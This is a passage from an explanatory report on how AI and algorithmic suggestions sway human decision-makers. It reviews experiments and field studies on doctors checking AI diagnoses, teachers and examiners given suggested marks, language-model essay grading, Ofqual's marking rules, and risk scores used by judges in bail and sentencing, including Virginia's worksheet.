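When the doctor disagrees with the weaker AI, each is about equally likely to be right, so the case is well worth a second look. With the stronger AI, the doctor has to pick out 15 AI errors from among 245 of their own. Unless the reasons on the screen look different when the AI is wrong, the sensible policy is to accept its diagnosis every time, which lets all 15 errors through. A patient is still much better off with the stronger AI, which is wrong in only 20 cases compared with 250 for the doctor alone, but the doctor's review adds almost no protection.

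In practice, AI and human mistakes are also correlated, because the cases that a good AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports that the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist went from right to wrong. Pathologists were therefore right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 readings, counting those 12 and the 27 in which the final diagnosis didn't match the software's. They gave up at least 31% of the right diagnoses that the software contradicted.

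Rare errors also give people little chance to grow wary. In an experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the quality of an AI's advice dropped partway through. Participants' performance fell sharply, then partly recovered, presumably as they noticed the advice had become unreliable.

Reasons are least useful when the AI has left something out. Across the models that Wu and colleagues tested, omissions made up more than 80% of the errors that could have caused severe harm. A doctor can find the argument for every test on a suggested plan sound and still not notice that the plan lacks the test the patient needs.

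## Suggested marks shown to teachers and examiners

No test can confirm an essay's mark, so to study whether teachers correct bad suggestions, researchers need student work whose mark is hard to dispute. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used exercises of this kind in an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers.

### A displayed mark of 5 out of 10

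Each teacher took a short online survey and read a student's five answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject. A list on the screen labelled each answer correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8 out of 10, and others saw only one, which made it 2. The screen also displayed a mark of 5, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The researchers chose both the mark's stated source and the quality of the work at random, so the 5 was three points too harsh for the better work and three points too lenient for the weaker work. The teachers then entered their own mark.

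The table gives the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark, in points:

| Displayed mark of 5 | Colleague label | AI label | Adjusted difference (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error was 22% larger when a harsh mark came from AI. This is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38, where the adjustment accounts for the teachers' age, subject, region and other characteristics. The simple difference between the averages is 0.20, or about 14%. The error is larger with AI on both calculations, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 22% figure alone would imply.

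The main measure was the average distance from the fair mark. Press coverage describes teachers as less likely to correct the AI, but that average doesn't show how many teachers made a correction. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or restored the 8, an extra 0.30 points would mean that 10 more teachers in every 100 kept the 5. The same average could also arise if many teachers raised the mark slightly less.

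The label made no reliable difference for lenient marks, but this estimate is imprecise, and its plausible range includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, they report, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

### The effect of the label and the effect of the mark

Every teacher in the experiment saw a suggested mark of 5. No group marked the work without a suggestion or saw a different mark beside the same work. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of adding an AI label to a displayed mark, but not how far the mark itself moved teachers.

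Goulas and colleagues write that teachers anchored strongly on the 5. The remaining errors of 1.4 to 1.9 points look large for a task that only required counting correct answers, but some teachers might have departed from the fair mark even without a suggestion. A teacher might give 7 to work with four correct answers because the wrong one concerned the most important idea, or give 3 to a weak student for trying. Several participants commented that marks should reflect illness, learning difficulties or a hard life at home.

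It is also unclear whether the label made teachers defer. If they had followed AI more than colleagues, the AI label would have led to lower marks when the displayed mark was harsh and higher marks when it was lenient. Marks were lower with the AI label in both cases, by about 0.3 points when the displayed mark was harsh and 0.1 when it was lenient, though the second figure could easily be chance. Perhaps the label made teachers a little stricter in general. Showing some teachers a correct mark would help separate the two explanations, because deferential teachers would keep it and stricter ones would lower it.

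Goulas and colleagues favour the explanation that teachers leave a strict AI's mark alone because the AI seems rigorous and competent. After giving their own mark, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, fairness, intentions, responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the mark. Perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. These percentages overlap because the researchers analysed each rating separately.

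The teachers' ratings are evidence against the idea that they left harsh AI marks alone because they thought the AI was more able than a colleague. They rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's even when the mark was harsh, although the difference was smaller than for lenient marks. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said that participants considered AI less competent, less fair and less accountable. Teachers gave their ratings after deciding on the mark, so a teacher who had kept the 5 may have rated the grader more generously to justify that decision.

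The label had a larger estimated effect on some teachers than on others. For harsh marks, it added 0.46 points of error among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a postgraduate degree, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those most confident with technology. The effect was close to zero in the corresponding comparison groups. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls it "counterintuitive and concerning" that the teachers most likely to be early adopters deferred most. This claim may be too strong, because a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another does not prove that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution, since the plausible ranges overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age.

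The public registration of the experiment in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) describes a comparison of AI and colleague labels among 600 teachers. It does not mention the comparison of harsh and lenient marks, on which the main finding depends. The registry lets researchers keep some details private, so they may still have planned that comparison in advance, but a replication by another team would make the finding more secure.

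### Trials that include teachers who see no mark

The same researchers have registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), in which they planned to recruit 1,500 teachers and have them grade several short pieces of work. For each piece, the teacher sees at random either no suggestion, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI marks are wrong. This design can measure how far a suggestion moves the average mark and whether teachers distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

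In a third trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), 3,000 teachers were to mark real handwritten work. One group would work without AI, an equal-sized group could use an ordinary chatbot, and the remaining third would get an assistant that gave either consistently fair or consistently harsh guidance. The design also varies the student's name to test whether AI reduces or increases name-based bias. Comparing the fair and harsh assistants would show how much of an AI's severity carries over into teachers' marks. The registry lists no results for either trial.

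### Essay examiners who see a machine's score

Researchers tested how displayed scores affect professional examiners long before chatbots. In *Scoring with the computer*, Attali, Lewis and Steier (2013) asked experienced raters to score essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. When raters could see a score from essay-marking software, their scores became more reliable but also more similar to the software's.

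Suggested marks can make examiners' marking more reliable without improving their judgement. Suppose two examiners would give an essay 10 and 16 out of 20, and both see a machine's suggested mark of 14. If each moves halfway towards it, they give 12 and 15. The gap between them falls from 6 points to 3, although neither has noticed anything new in the essay. If the software gives too little weight to originality, both examiners' marks now do too.

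That would defeat the purpose of using human raters. Attali and colleagues note that testing programmes still need people because software is limited in judging content and other higher-order qualities of writing. Their experiment also found that using a finer scale, with 18 points, made raters more reliable without depending on a machine's score.

Help from AI can also make marks more accurate. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports an experiment in which expert graders received feedback from a language model. It measures agreement with reference scores by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual statistic in this field:

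QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks for each essay) ÷ (average squared gap if the marks were paired at random)

A quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the difference between scores, one disagreement of four points counts as much as sixteen disagreements of one point. The experts' QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.77 with the AI's help, while an automated scoring system reached 0.73 on the same essays. The experts therefore did better than they would have by copying the automated scores, though an average does not measure how often they accepted an error.

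### How closely AI marks match human marks

The harm a teacher does by following an AI's marks depends on how good those marks are. In the largest recent comparison at universities, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three language models marked 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan had already marked. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all run in March 2026.

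The best QWK was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Even the most accurate method was wrong by an average of about 5 points out of 100 at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model or prompt was best everywhere, so a good result at one university is weak evidence of how the same system would perform at another.

Earlier evidence is also mixed. Corsi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gaggioli and colleagues in which machine marks did not agree significantly with instructors' marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a QWK of about 0.6 for overall essay scores from Llama-3.1-70B, an older model with downloadable weights.

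The errors in the university study had a clear pattern. The models gave too many marks in the middle of the scale:

| Mark from university staff | Average AI mark in comparison |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 points higher |
| 50–59 | 2.9 points higher |
| 60–64 | 1.7 points lower |
| 65–69 | 3.9 points lower |
| 70 or above | 11.9 points lower |

Corsi and colleagues report that Wetzler and colleagues found the same tendency in psychology essays in 2025. So AI marks weak work leniently and strong work harshly. All three models were also slightly harsh on average, by 0.8 to 4.2 points depending on the model and university.

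Part of this pattern would appear even if a second person marked the assignments, because some top marks come from an unusually generous first marker. Corsi and colleagues cite studies of British psychology degrees in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If both markers use the same spread of marks, a 10-point difference between two assignments in the first marker's marks predicts a difference of 4.7 to 9.3 points in the second's. In the AI models' marks, it predicted a difference of only 2.5 to 3 points. The models therefore compress the scale more than a second human marker would, but the 12-point gaps overstate how far their marks were from those the work deserved.

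This compression could change an assignment's degree class even if the teacher only partly accepts the AI's mark. In the British system, 70 or above is a First. A teacher who thinks an essay deserves 74 and sees an AI mark of 62 might settle on 68, and the student would miss a First. A teacher who thinks an essay deserves 44 and sees a 56 might settle on 50, which would move the essay up a class. Moving halfway to the AI's mark is a poor rule for very good or very poor work, because the AI's errors there don't average out to zero.

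Teachers can't easily correct the problem with a better prompt. Telling the models not to bunch marks in the middle did not improve any of them, and neither did giving them the university's full marking criteria. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching its marks to match the spread of human marks raised the average error to 7.6, because it also magnified the mistakes on individual assignments.

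A second opinion from another model may falsely reassure a teacher. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be the human marker's, since an overgenerous human mark makes every model look harsh. But if several models share a weakness, their agreement is only weak evidence that a mark is right. The models were also nearly consistent when they re-marked the same work, so repeating the request would rarely expose an error.

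Marking products can behave differently from the models they are built on. Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, tested two widely used tools and found that they gave considerably different marks to identical work. The tools also tended to give higher marks to students who copied the tools' suggested wording than to students who made equivalent improvements in their own words. A teacher who sees only one mark from such a tool cannot know what mark another attempt would have produced.

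Claims that AI is harsh depend on the human marks used for comparison. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports that models were strict about writing mechanics, and suggests that they may hold every student to the standard of an ideal native speaker. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines 977 Brazilian practice essays, each with a single set of human scores and no record of who gave them. Such data can show that one model is stricter than another, but they are weaker evidence that a model is stricter than human examiners in general.

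### How testing programmes combine human and machine scores

Large testing programmes had to deal with unreliable markers long before language models. High-stakes tests typically use more than one human rater and resolve large discrepancies, according to Zhang's (2013) article for ETS, the American testing organisation. ETS's later scoring standards, *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), distinguish programmes that use human ratings only, automated scores only, or both. The standards set no single threshold for acceptable accuracy, because the right threshold depends on the test and its stakes.

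A programme that uses both human and machine scores can average them, or use the machine's score only as a check and send the essay to another person when the two are far apart. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's 2026 working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes several other arrangements. If AI marks first, people could re-mark all or part of the work, or experts could just monitor the overall statistics. Or people could mark the work and AI could look for possible mistakes.

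A check for disagreement between human and machine scores works best if the human rater has not seen the machine's score. Seeing it makes the two scores agree more often, so the check can miss essays that need another reading. Suppose a rule sends an essay to another examiner when the scores differ by two points on a six-point scale. The software gives an essay 3, and a rater who has not seen that score gives it 5, so another examiner reads it. If the rater had seen the 3 and compromised on 4, the gap would have been one point and nobody would have reviewed the essay.

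Averaging also works better when the rater marks without seeing the software's mark. Suppose the rater's and the software's errors are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 6 marks. The average of two independent marks then has an error with a standard deviation of 6 ÷ √2, or about 4.2. If the rater first moves halfway toward the software's mark and the programme then averages the two, the programme counts part of the software's mark twice, giving it three-quarters of the weight. The standard deviation rises to 6 × √(0.25² + 0.75²), or about 4.7.

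When a teacher edits a mark suggested by an AI, the edited mark is usually final. If it falls exactly halfway between the AI's mark and the one the teacher would have given alone, it equals the average of two independent marks and is just as accurate. But a testing programme that combines separate human and AI marks can apply the same weight to every student, while a teacher may accept one suggestion in full and ignore the next. The programme also keeps a record of the human mark. A school that stores only edited marks cannot tell whether close agreement means that the AI is accurate or that its teachers follow it, unless the teachers record a provisional mark before seeing the AI's.

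Some programmes try to save examiners' time by having people review only uncertain cases. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marks matched benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, and the system referred answers to people when its confidence was low. This works only if low confidence is a good indicator of error. Corsi and colleagues prompted their three models for confidence estimates and found them uninformative. Disagreement between the models was not a dependable warning either, since their marks were closest to each other at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched human marks worst.

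Teachers may prefer to use AI for comments rather than marks. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a pilot with 19 American teachers valued quick written feedback from an AI platform but distrusted its automated scoring. Such distrust may not protect teachers from anchoring, because participants in the Greek experiment were also sceptical of AI grading and still left more of a harsh AI mark's error uncorrected.

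### What England's exams regulator requires

Ofqual (2024) does not allow exam boards and other awarding organisations to use AI as the only marker of a student's work, because its rules require human judgment in marking decisions. It also considers the risks of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks too great when results affect students' futures. It does allow AI to support human marking and check its quality.

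The first reason follows from Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The ban on AI as the sole marker also applies when a school or college marks the work itself. In slides for exam staff, Ofqual (2026) says the ban covers every component of a qualification, including assessments outside the exam hall.

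Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy document on 16 July 2026. It describes its approach as unchanged and promises to enable safe innovation in a notice reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The ban applies to regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, not to the marks teachers give for ordinary classwork.

The 2024 policy did not specify whether a human marker may see an AI's mark before choosing one. The recorded mark is the same whether an examiner reads an essay closely before agreeing with a suggested 14 or approves it after a glance, though in the second case the examiner has arguably left the decision to the AI. Beyond the ban on AI as the sole marker, Williamson writes that using AI as the primary marker would also break the current rules. The working paper leaves open how much human involvement is enough, and notes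 that thorough human review could cancel out the savings that make AI marking attractive.

Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He warned that the present system of letting students request a second human review would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI were the primary marker. The AI's original mark could also influence the appeal if the reviewer can see it.

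## Risk scores in experiments with judges and lay people

Predictions about defendants, unlike essay marks, can eventually be checked against records of whether a released person missed court or was arrested again. Researchers can therefore test how much a risk score changes people's predictions and whether it makes them more accurate.

Researchers usually use vignette experiments to study how risk scores affect people's judgments. Participants read short descriptions of real past defendants, typically giving age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predict what each one did after release. Some participants, chosen at random, also see a risk score.

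Most participants are lay people recruited online. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) used lay people partly because judges differ in their experience with risk tools and in local attitudes toward jail. Random assignment would even out these differences in a large sample of judges, so they are mainly a problem for small studies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) adds that experiments with lay people can expose problems before a court adopts a tool, and that judges have shown many of the same biases as lay people.

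The results may still not carry over to courts. Lay participants lack a judge's expertise and usually only make predictions, as *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out, while a judge has to decide what happens to someone. The descriptions are also tidier than a real case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, notes that judges also read police reports and victims' statements, which can distract them.

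### Real scores and altered scores

Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo ran two experiments with COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that many American courts use. In the first, 225 online participants read descriptions of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. A third of the participants saw only the descriptions, a third also saw each defendant's COMPAS score out of 10, and a third saw the score with a warning about possible bias against minorities. The participants gave each defendant their own risk score and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years.

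Participants answered the yes-or-no question correctly 54.2% of the time without the COMPAS score, 51.0% with it, and 53.5% with the score and the warning. These differences could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65.0% of the time. With 75 people in each group, the score could plausibly have any effect from lowering accuracy by about 7 percentage points to raising it by about 1, so a large benefit is unlikely.

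In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed one group each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other group the same score raised by three, within the limits of 0 and 10. The participants' own scores averaged 3.88 in the low group and 5.96 in the high group. They describe the low group's scores as 42.3% lower, though by these averages they were about 35% lower. The average anchoring index was 0.57, meaning that the gap between the two groups' own scores was more than half the gap between the scores they were shown.

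The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. The first measured how often people were right, and a risk score can change many answers without changing that rate if as many become wrong as become right. The second measured where people placed defendants on a ten-point scale, and a person's rating can shift without changing their yes-or-no answer.

Real scores also tend to be closer to what people already think. Suppose a participant would rate a defendant 6 and gives the displayed score half the weight. A real score of 7 moves the rating to 6.5, which probably leaves the yes-or-no answer unchanged. Altered scores of 4 and 10 would move it to 5 and 8. Some of that movement is sensible, since the participants had no reason to think the scores were false. The experiment shows that a badly wrong score would have changed their ratings a lot, but not that they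 gave COMPAS more weight than it deserved.

### Why advice changed only 7.6% of predictions

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to read descriptions of 50 defendants from the same county and predict whether each would commit a crime within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction for each defendant and answered again. The researchers told them that the program was right 68% of the time.

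The participants at first disagreed with the program on 1,458 of their 5,150 predictions, and they switched to its answer in 340 of those cases, or 23%. In the other 3,692 cases they already agreed with the program and had no reason to change, though they switched to disagreeing in 50. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the overall rate of change, 390 of 5,150 predictions or 7.6%, as evidence that algorithmic advice has a modest effect, but that rate includes the cases where participants already agreed.

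If the participants wanted to be right, switching in only 23% of disagreements was too little. Their first answers were right 60.2% of the time, compared with 68% for the program, so the program was right in about 64% of their disagreements. Switching every time would have raised their accuracy by almost 8 points, but it rose by only 1.4. This underuse of the program's advice is automation neglect, although participants may also have had reasons, not visible in the averages, for switching in some cases and not others.

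Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that a prediction of no new crime influenced people more than a prediction of a new crime. Participants changed their answers in 8.45% of cases after the lenient prediction and 5.7% after the harsh one. But they also disagreed with the lenient prediction more often, so they had more chances to change their answers to match it. The published totals imply that when participants disagreed with the program, they adopted its harsh prediction at least 26% of the time and its lenient one at most 23% of the time, so they were not more likely to follow lenient advice.

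In follow-up experiments, participants did not follow the program more when they learned the true outcome after each case or when the researchers paid them for correct answers. They followed it more when the researchers paid them to follow it. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect of feedback or of payment for accuracy.

### Better predictions, but worse than the algorithm's

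Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a stronger influence on a finer scale. Their 554 lay participants each estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely 25 defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some also saw an algorithm's estimate. For each defendant, Green and Chen compared the average estimates of the two groups:

influence = (average with the score − average without it) ÷ (score − average without it)

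This measure, the weight of advice calculated between groups instead of within one person, averaged 0.61. Nobody answered twice, so chance changes between a first and second answer could not inflate it. The figure may be higher than in the bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues because participants could move partway toward the score and had not already committed to an answer.

Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 if not. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75. Participants averaged 0.756 without the algorithm's estimate and 0.786 with it, while the algorithm alone averaged 0.807. Seeing the estimate raised participants' average by a little over half as much as copying it would have.

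The same researchers tested several ways of presenting the estimate in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), with 1,156 lay participants in the pretrial part. Simply displaying it raised the average score from 0.750 to 0.774. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the estimate did better, at 0.782. Those who learned the outcome after each case scored 0.751. After the first outcome, many of them began to predict 0% or 100%, as if they had to guess what would happen instead of estimating how likely it was. This may partly explain why feedback did not help in the bail experiment either.

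Green and Chen also report that participants could not judge how accurate the algorithm was. This is not very surprising, because most participants never learned the outcomes. Everyone also saw estimates from the same algorithm, so its measured accuracy varied only with which defendants each person read about. A better test would give some people an accurate algorithm and others an inaccurate one.

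### Different influence for Black and white defendants

In *Disparate Interactions*, when the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's unaided average, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When the estimate was lower, the influence was about 0.6 for both. The algorithm therefore led participants to raise their estimates more readily for Black defendants.

The higher estimates raised participants' average risk estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that chance could explain. An analysis of individual predictions found a similar difference with less uncertainty. In the larger experiment, the corresponding influences were 0.50 and 0.12 when participants simply saw the algorithm's estimate.

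Green and Chen suggest that participants partly counted the same facts twice. The algorithm already accounted for earlier convictions, but participants raised their estimates further for defendants with many. Black defendants in the data had more earlier convictions on average, and race also seemed to affect the estimates directly. The double counting resembles the mistake of the radiologists who treated an AI's reading as independent of their own.

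Racial differences appeared in every version of the larger experiment and were smallest when participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In that version, the gap between Black and white defendants in how far participants departed from the algorithm's estimate fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. Green and Chen also report an 81.5% reduction in the gap in influence, but that comparison is less reliable because they measured influence from each person's own first answer in this version and from another group's average in the others.

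### A score can change how much risk matters

A risk score could make people better at estimating risk and still change their decisions in unintended ways. Green and Chen's 2021 experiment tested this with 2,140 lay participants, about half of whom dealt with bail and the rest with home-improvement loans. Some estimated risk, and others decided whether to detain a defendant or refuse a loan. Green and Chen kept these tasks separate because asking people to estimate risk would have made them think about it more when deciding.

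They then compared decisions about defendants whom people considered equally risky. Their model implies these detention rates:

| Average estimate of the defendant's risk | Detained without the score | Detained with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 28% | about 22% |
| 60% | about 70% | about 79% |

Decisions depended more on risk when the score was on screen. In simulations based on these results, this change reduced pretrial detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, so the racial gap grew by 1.9 points.

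Part of the steeper pattern may have another cause. Green and Chen did not know how risky each decision-maker thought a defendant was, so they used the average estimate of other participants. If seeing a score makes people's estimates more alike, that average will be closer to each person's own estimate, and decisions will seem to depend more strongly on risk. They rule out a related explanation, that the score merely made people more confident.

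In the loan experiment, showing the algorithm's estimates lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet the share of loans they refused barely changed. Green and Chen conclude that people became more averse to risk, but the algorithm's estimates may instead have changed only how people expressed risk as a percentage, much as the raccoon affected guesses about the giraffe's weight. Participants could have considered an applicant just as risky as before but given a lower number.

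People notice more easily that they have followed a score than that their standard for a decision has changed. In *Disparate Interactions*, participants who said they had relied heavily on the algorithm generally had. In the 2021 experiment, people who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, although their own decisions depended more on risk.

### The same score for a poor and an affluent defendant

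*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020), the best-known experiment of this kind with practising judges, tested a change in standards more directly. In it, 340 judges with sentencing experience each chose probation, jail or prison for one fictional defendant convicted of a drug offence. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had left high school early or a computer technician with a degree. Half of the descriptions included risk information, which was the same for both men.

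Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary with long quotations from the article, gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison:

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The risk information raised the poor defendant's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the affluent defendant's by about the same amount. A study that reported only the average across both defendants would have found almost no effect.

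Anchoring alone cannot explain this result, because the same information moved sentences in opposite directions. Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges without the information treated poverty as a hardship that made the defendant less blameworthy, while judges who had it may have focused on future crime and seen poverty as a sign of danger. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not measure what judges thought about blame or risk. It is also unclear whether the judges thought the poor defendant more likely to reoffend or simply gave the same risk more weight.

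With about 85 judges for each description, the 30-point difference between the two effects could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points. The researchers had tentatively expected the risk information to affect both defendants the same way, which makes a replication more important. They chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, and they warn that the effect would probably be weaker in court, where judges know more about the defendant.

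Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment that is also consistent with a greater focus on risk. In it, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one, when they saw a risk assessment. We would expect the same result if the students had simply learned something from the assessment.

### Sentences proposed by an AI

There is very little evidence on how professional judges respond when an AI proposes a sentence. Risk-score experiments are a poor substitute because a judge has to translate a score into a punishment but can adopt a proposed sentence of 14 months unchanged.

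Recent studies have compared language models with judges instead. *Comparing AI and human judges* (2026), a pilot study, reports that models proposed sentences about as severe as those of human judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude were more consistent than judges and closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves were. The study uses closeness to that average as a cautious measure of accuracy. But a model that always chose a middling sentence would score well on this measure, and if judges as a group are too harsh, a model that matches their average is too harsh too. Neither study tested whether judges would change their sentences after seeing a model's.

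Experiments with lay people address the question more directly. Researchers in Japan ran two online experiments, each with more than 1,700 participants, to test whether jurors choosing sentences in murder cases defer more to a judge's view or to an AI's. Like the Greek marking experiment, this comparison measures the effect of labelling an opinion as a judge's or an AI's, but not the effect of the opinion itself.

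For judges, the closest evidence is still the German research on prosecutors' demands described earlier. Judges might resist an AI's proposal more than a prosecutor's because they distrust the software, or less because a prosecutor has an obvious reason to ask for too much. To find out, researchers would have to give judges the same case with no proposal, a low one or a high one, and vary whether the proposal seems to come from an AI or a person.

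## Risk scores and recommendations in working courts

In experiments with short case descriptions, risk scores change people's predictions, but those predictions don't affect whether anyone is jailed. Judges in court may lose their jobs over a release that ends badly, and they see the same kind of score repeatedly. Nearly all the scores in the field studies come from points checklists, which are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one crime-prediction tool in real use that relied on advanced machine learning.

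### A tick on Virginia's sentencing worksheet

In 1994, Virginia's legislature set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. To meet it, the state used a risk score, which courts adopted statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for factors such as age, employment and criminal record. If the total is below a cut-off, the box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked on the worksheet's cover page. The alternative is usually probation, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. The judge is free to reject the recommendation.

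Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of the tick by comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off. Defendants who score just below the line are almost the same as those just above it, except that only one group gets a recommendation. In a 2019 draft, they report that defendants just below the line were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. The online appendix to the final article (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) gives the difference in sentence length as 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months, though the true difference could plausibly be from 0.2 to 3.3 months.

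Some of this influence may have been on prosecutors. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecutor can see the score while negotiating the plea.

### Why incarceration did not fall statewide

If the tick kept people out of jail, incarceration should have fallen after July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by comparing defendants who qualified for the score with those who did not, before and after courts adopted it. In one version of the analysis, of 64,594 sentences, incarceration rose by 1 percentage point among those who qualified, though the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7 points. New felony convictions within three years did not fall either.

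The two results are compatible because a comparison at the cut-off shows only how the two sides differ, not whether the total changed. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants near the line would have gone to jail without the score. If 72 of every 100 just below the line now go, and 78 of every 100 just above it, the gap is 6 percentage points but the total has not changed. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that something like this happened, and that judges responded as much to an empty box as to a tick. The legislature had intended the score only to reduce sentences, but a defendant without a tick now looked like someone the state did not consider low-risk.

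The numbers support this explanation. If a tick had made a quarter of the eligible defendants 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and nothing had changed for the rest, the overall rate would have fallen by 1.5 points. The data rule out a fall that large. The 2019 draft also estimates that sentences became about 10% longer for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and about 7% shorter for the fifth with the lowest.

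Another study of the same tool sounds much more favourable. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes an analysis by Yi-Jen Ho of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. A recommendation raised low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by almost a month on average. These figures measure the effect on people who received a recommendation, so they agree with the difference that Stevenson and Doleac found at the cut-off. They don't show that the tool reduced incarceration in Virginia as a whole, because they leave out any defendants who went to jail for lack of a recommendation.

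Ho also concludes that following the tool's advice reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommended alternative, compared with almost 26% when the judge chose incarceration. But judges presumably jailed the people who worried them most, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever the sentence. In that case, the gap is evidence that judges saw risks the score missed. Stevenson and Doleac's draft gives this reading some support. In their comparison at the cut-off, they found that incarceration lowered reoffending over the following years.

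### Young defendants and a weak score

Judges in Virginia rejected most of the recommendations. In the 2019 draft, 44% of the defendants recommended for an alternative punishment received one. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the risk score, while having been to jail or prison five or more times as an adult adds only 9. But judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people because they consider them less responsible for their actions. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive an alternative punishment.

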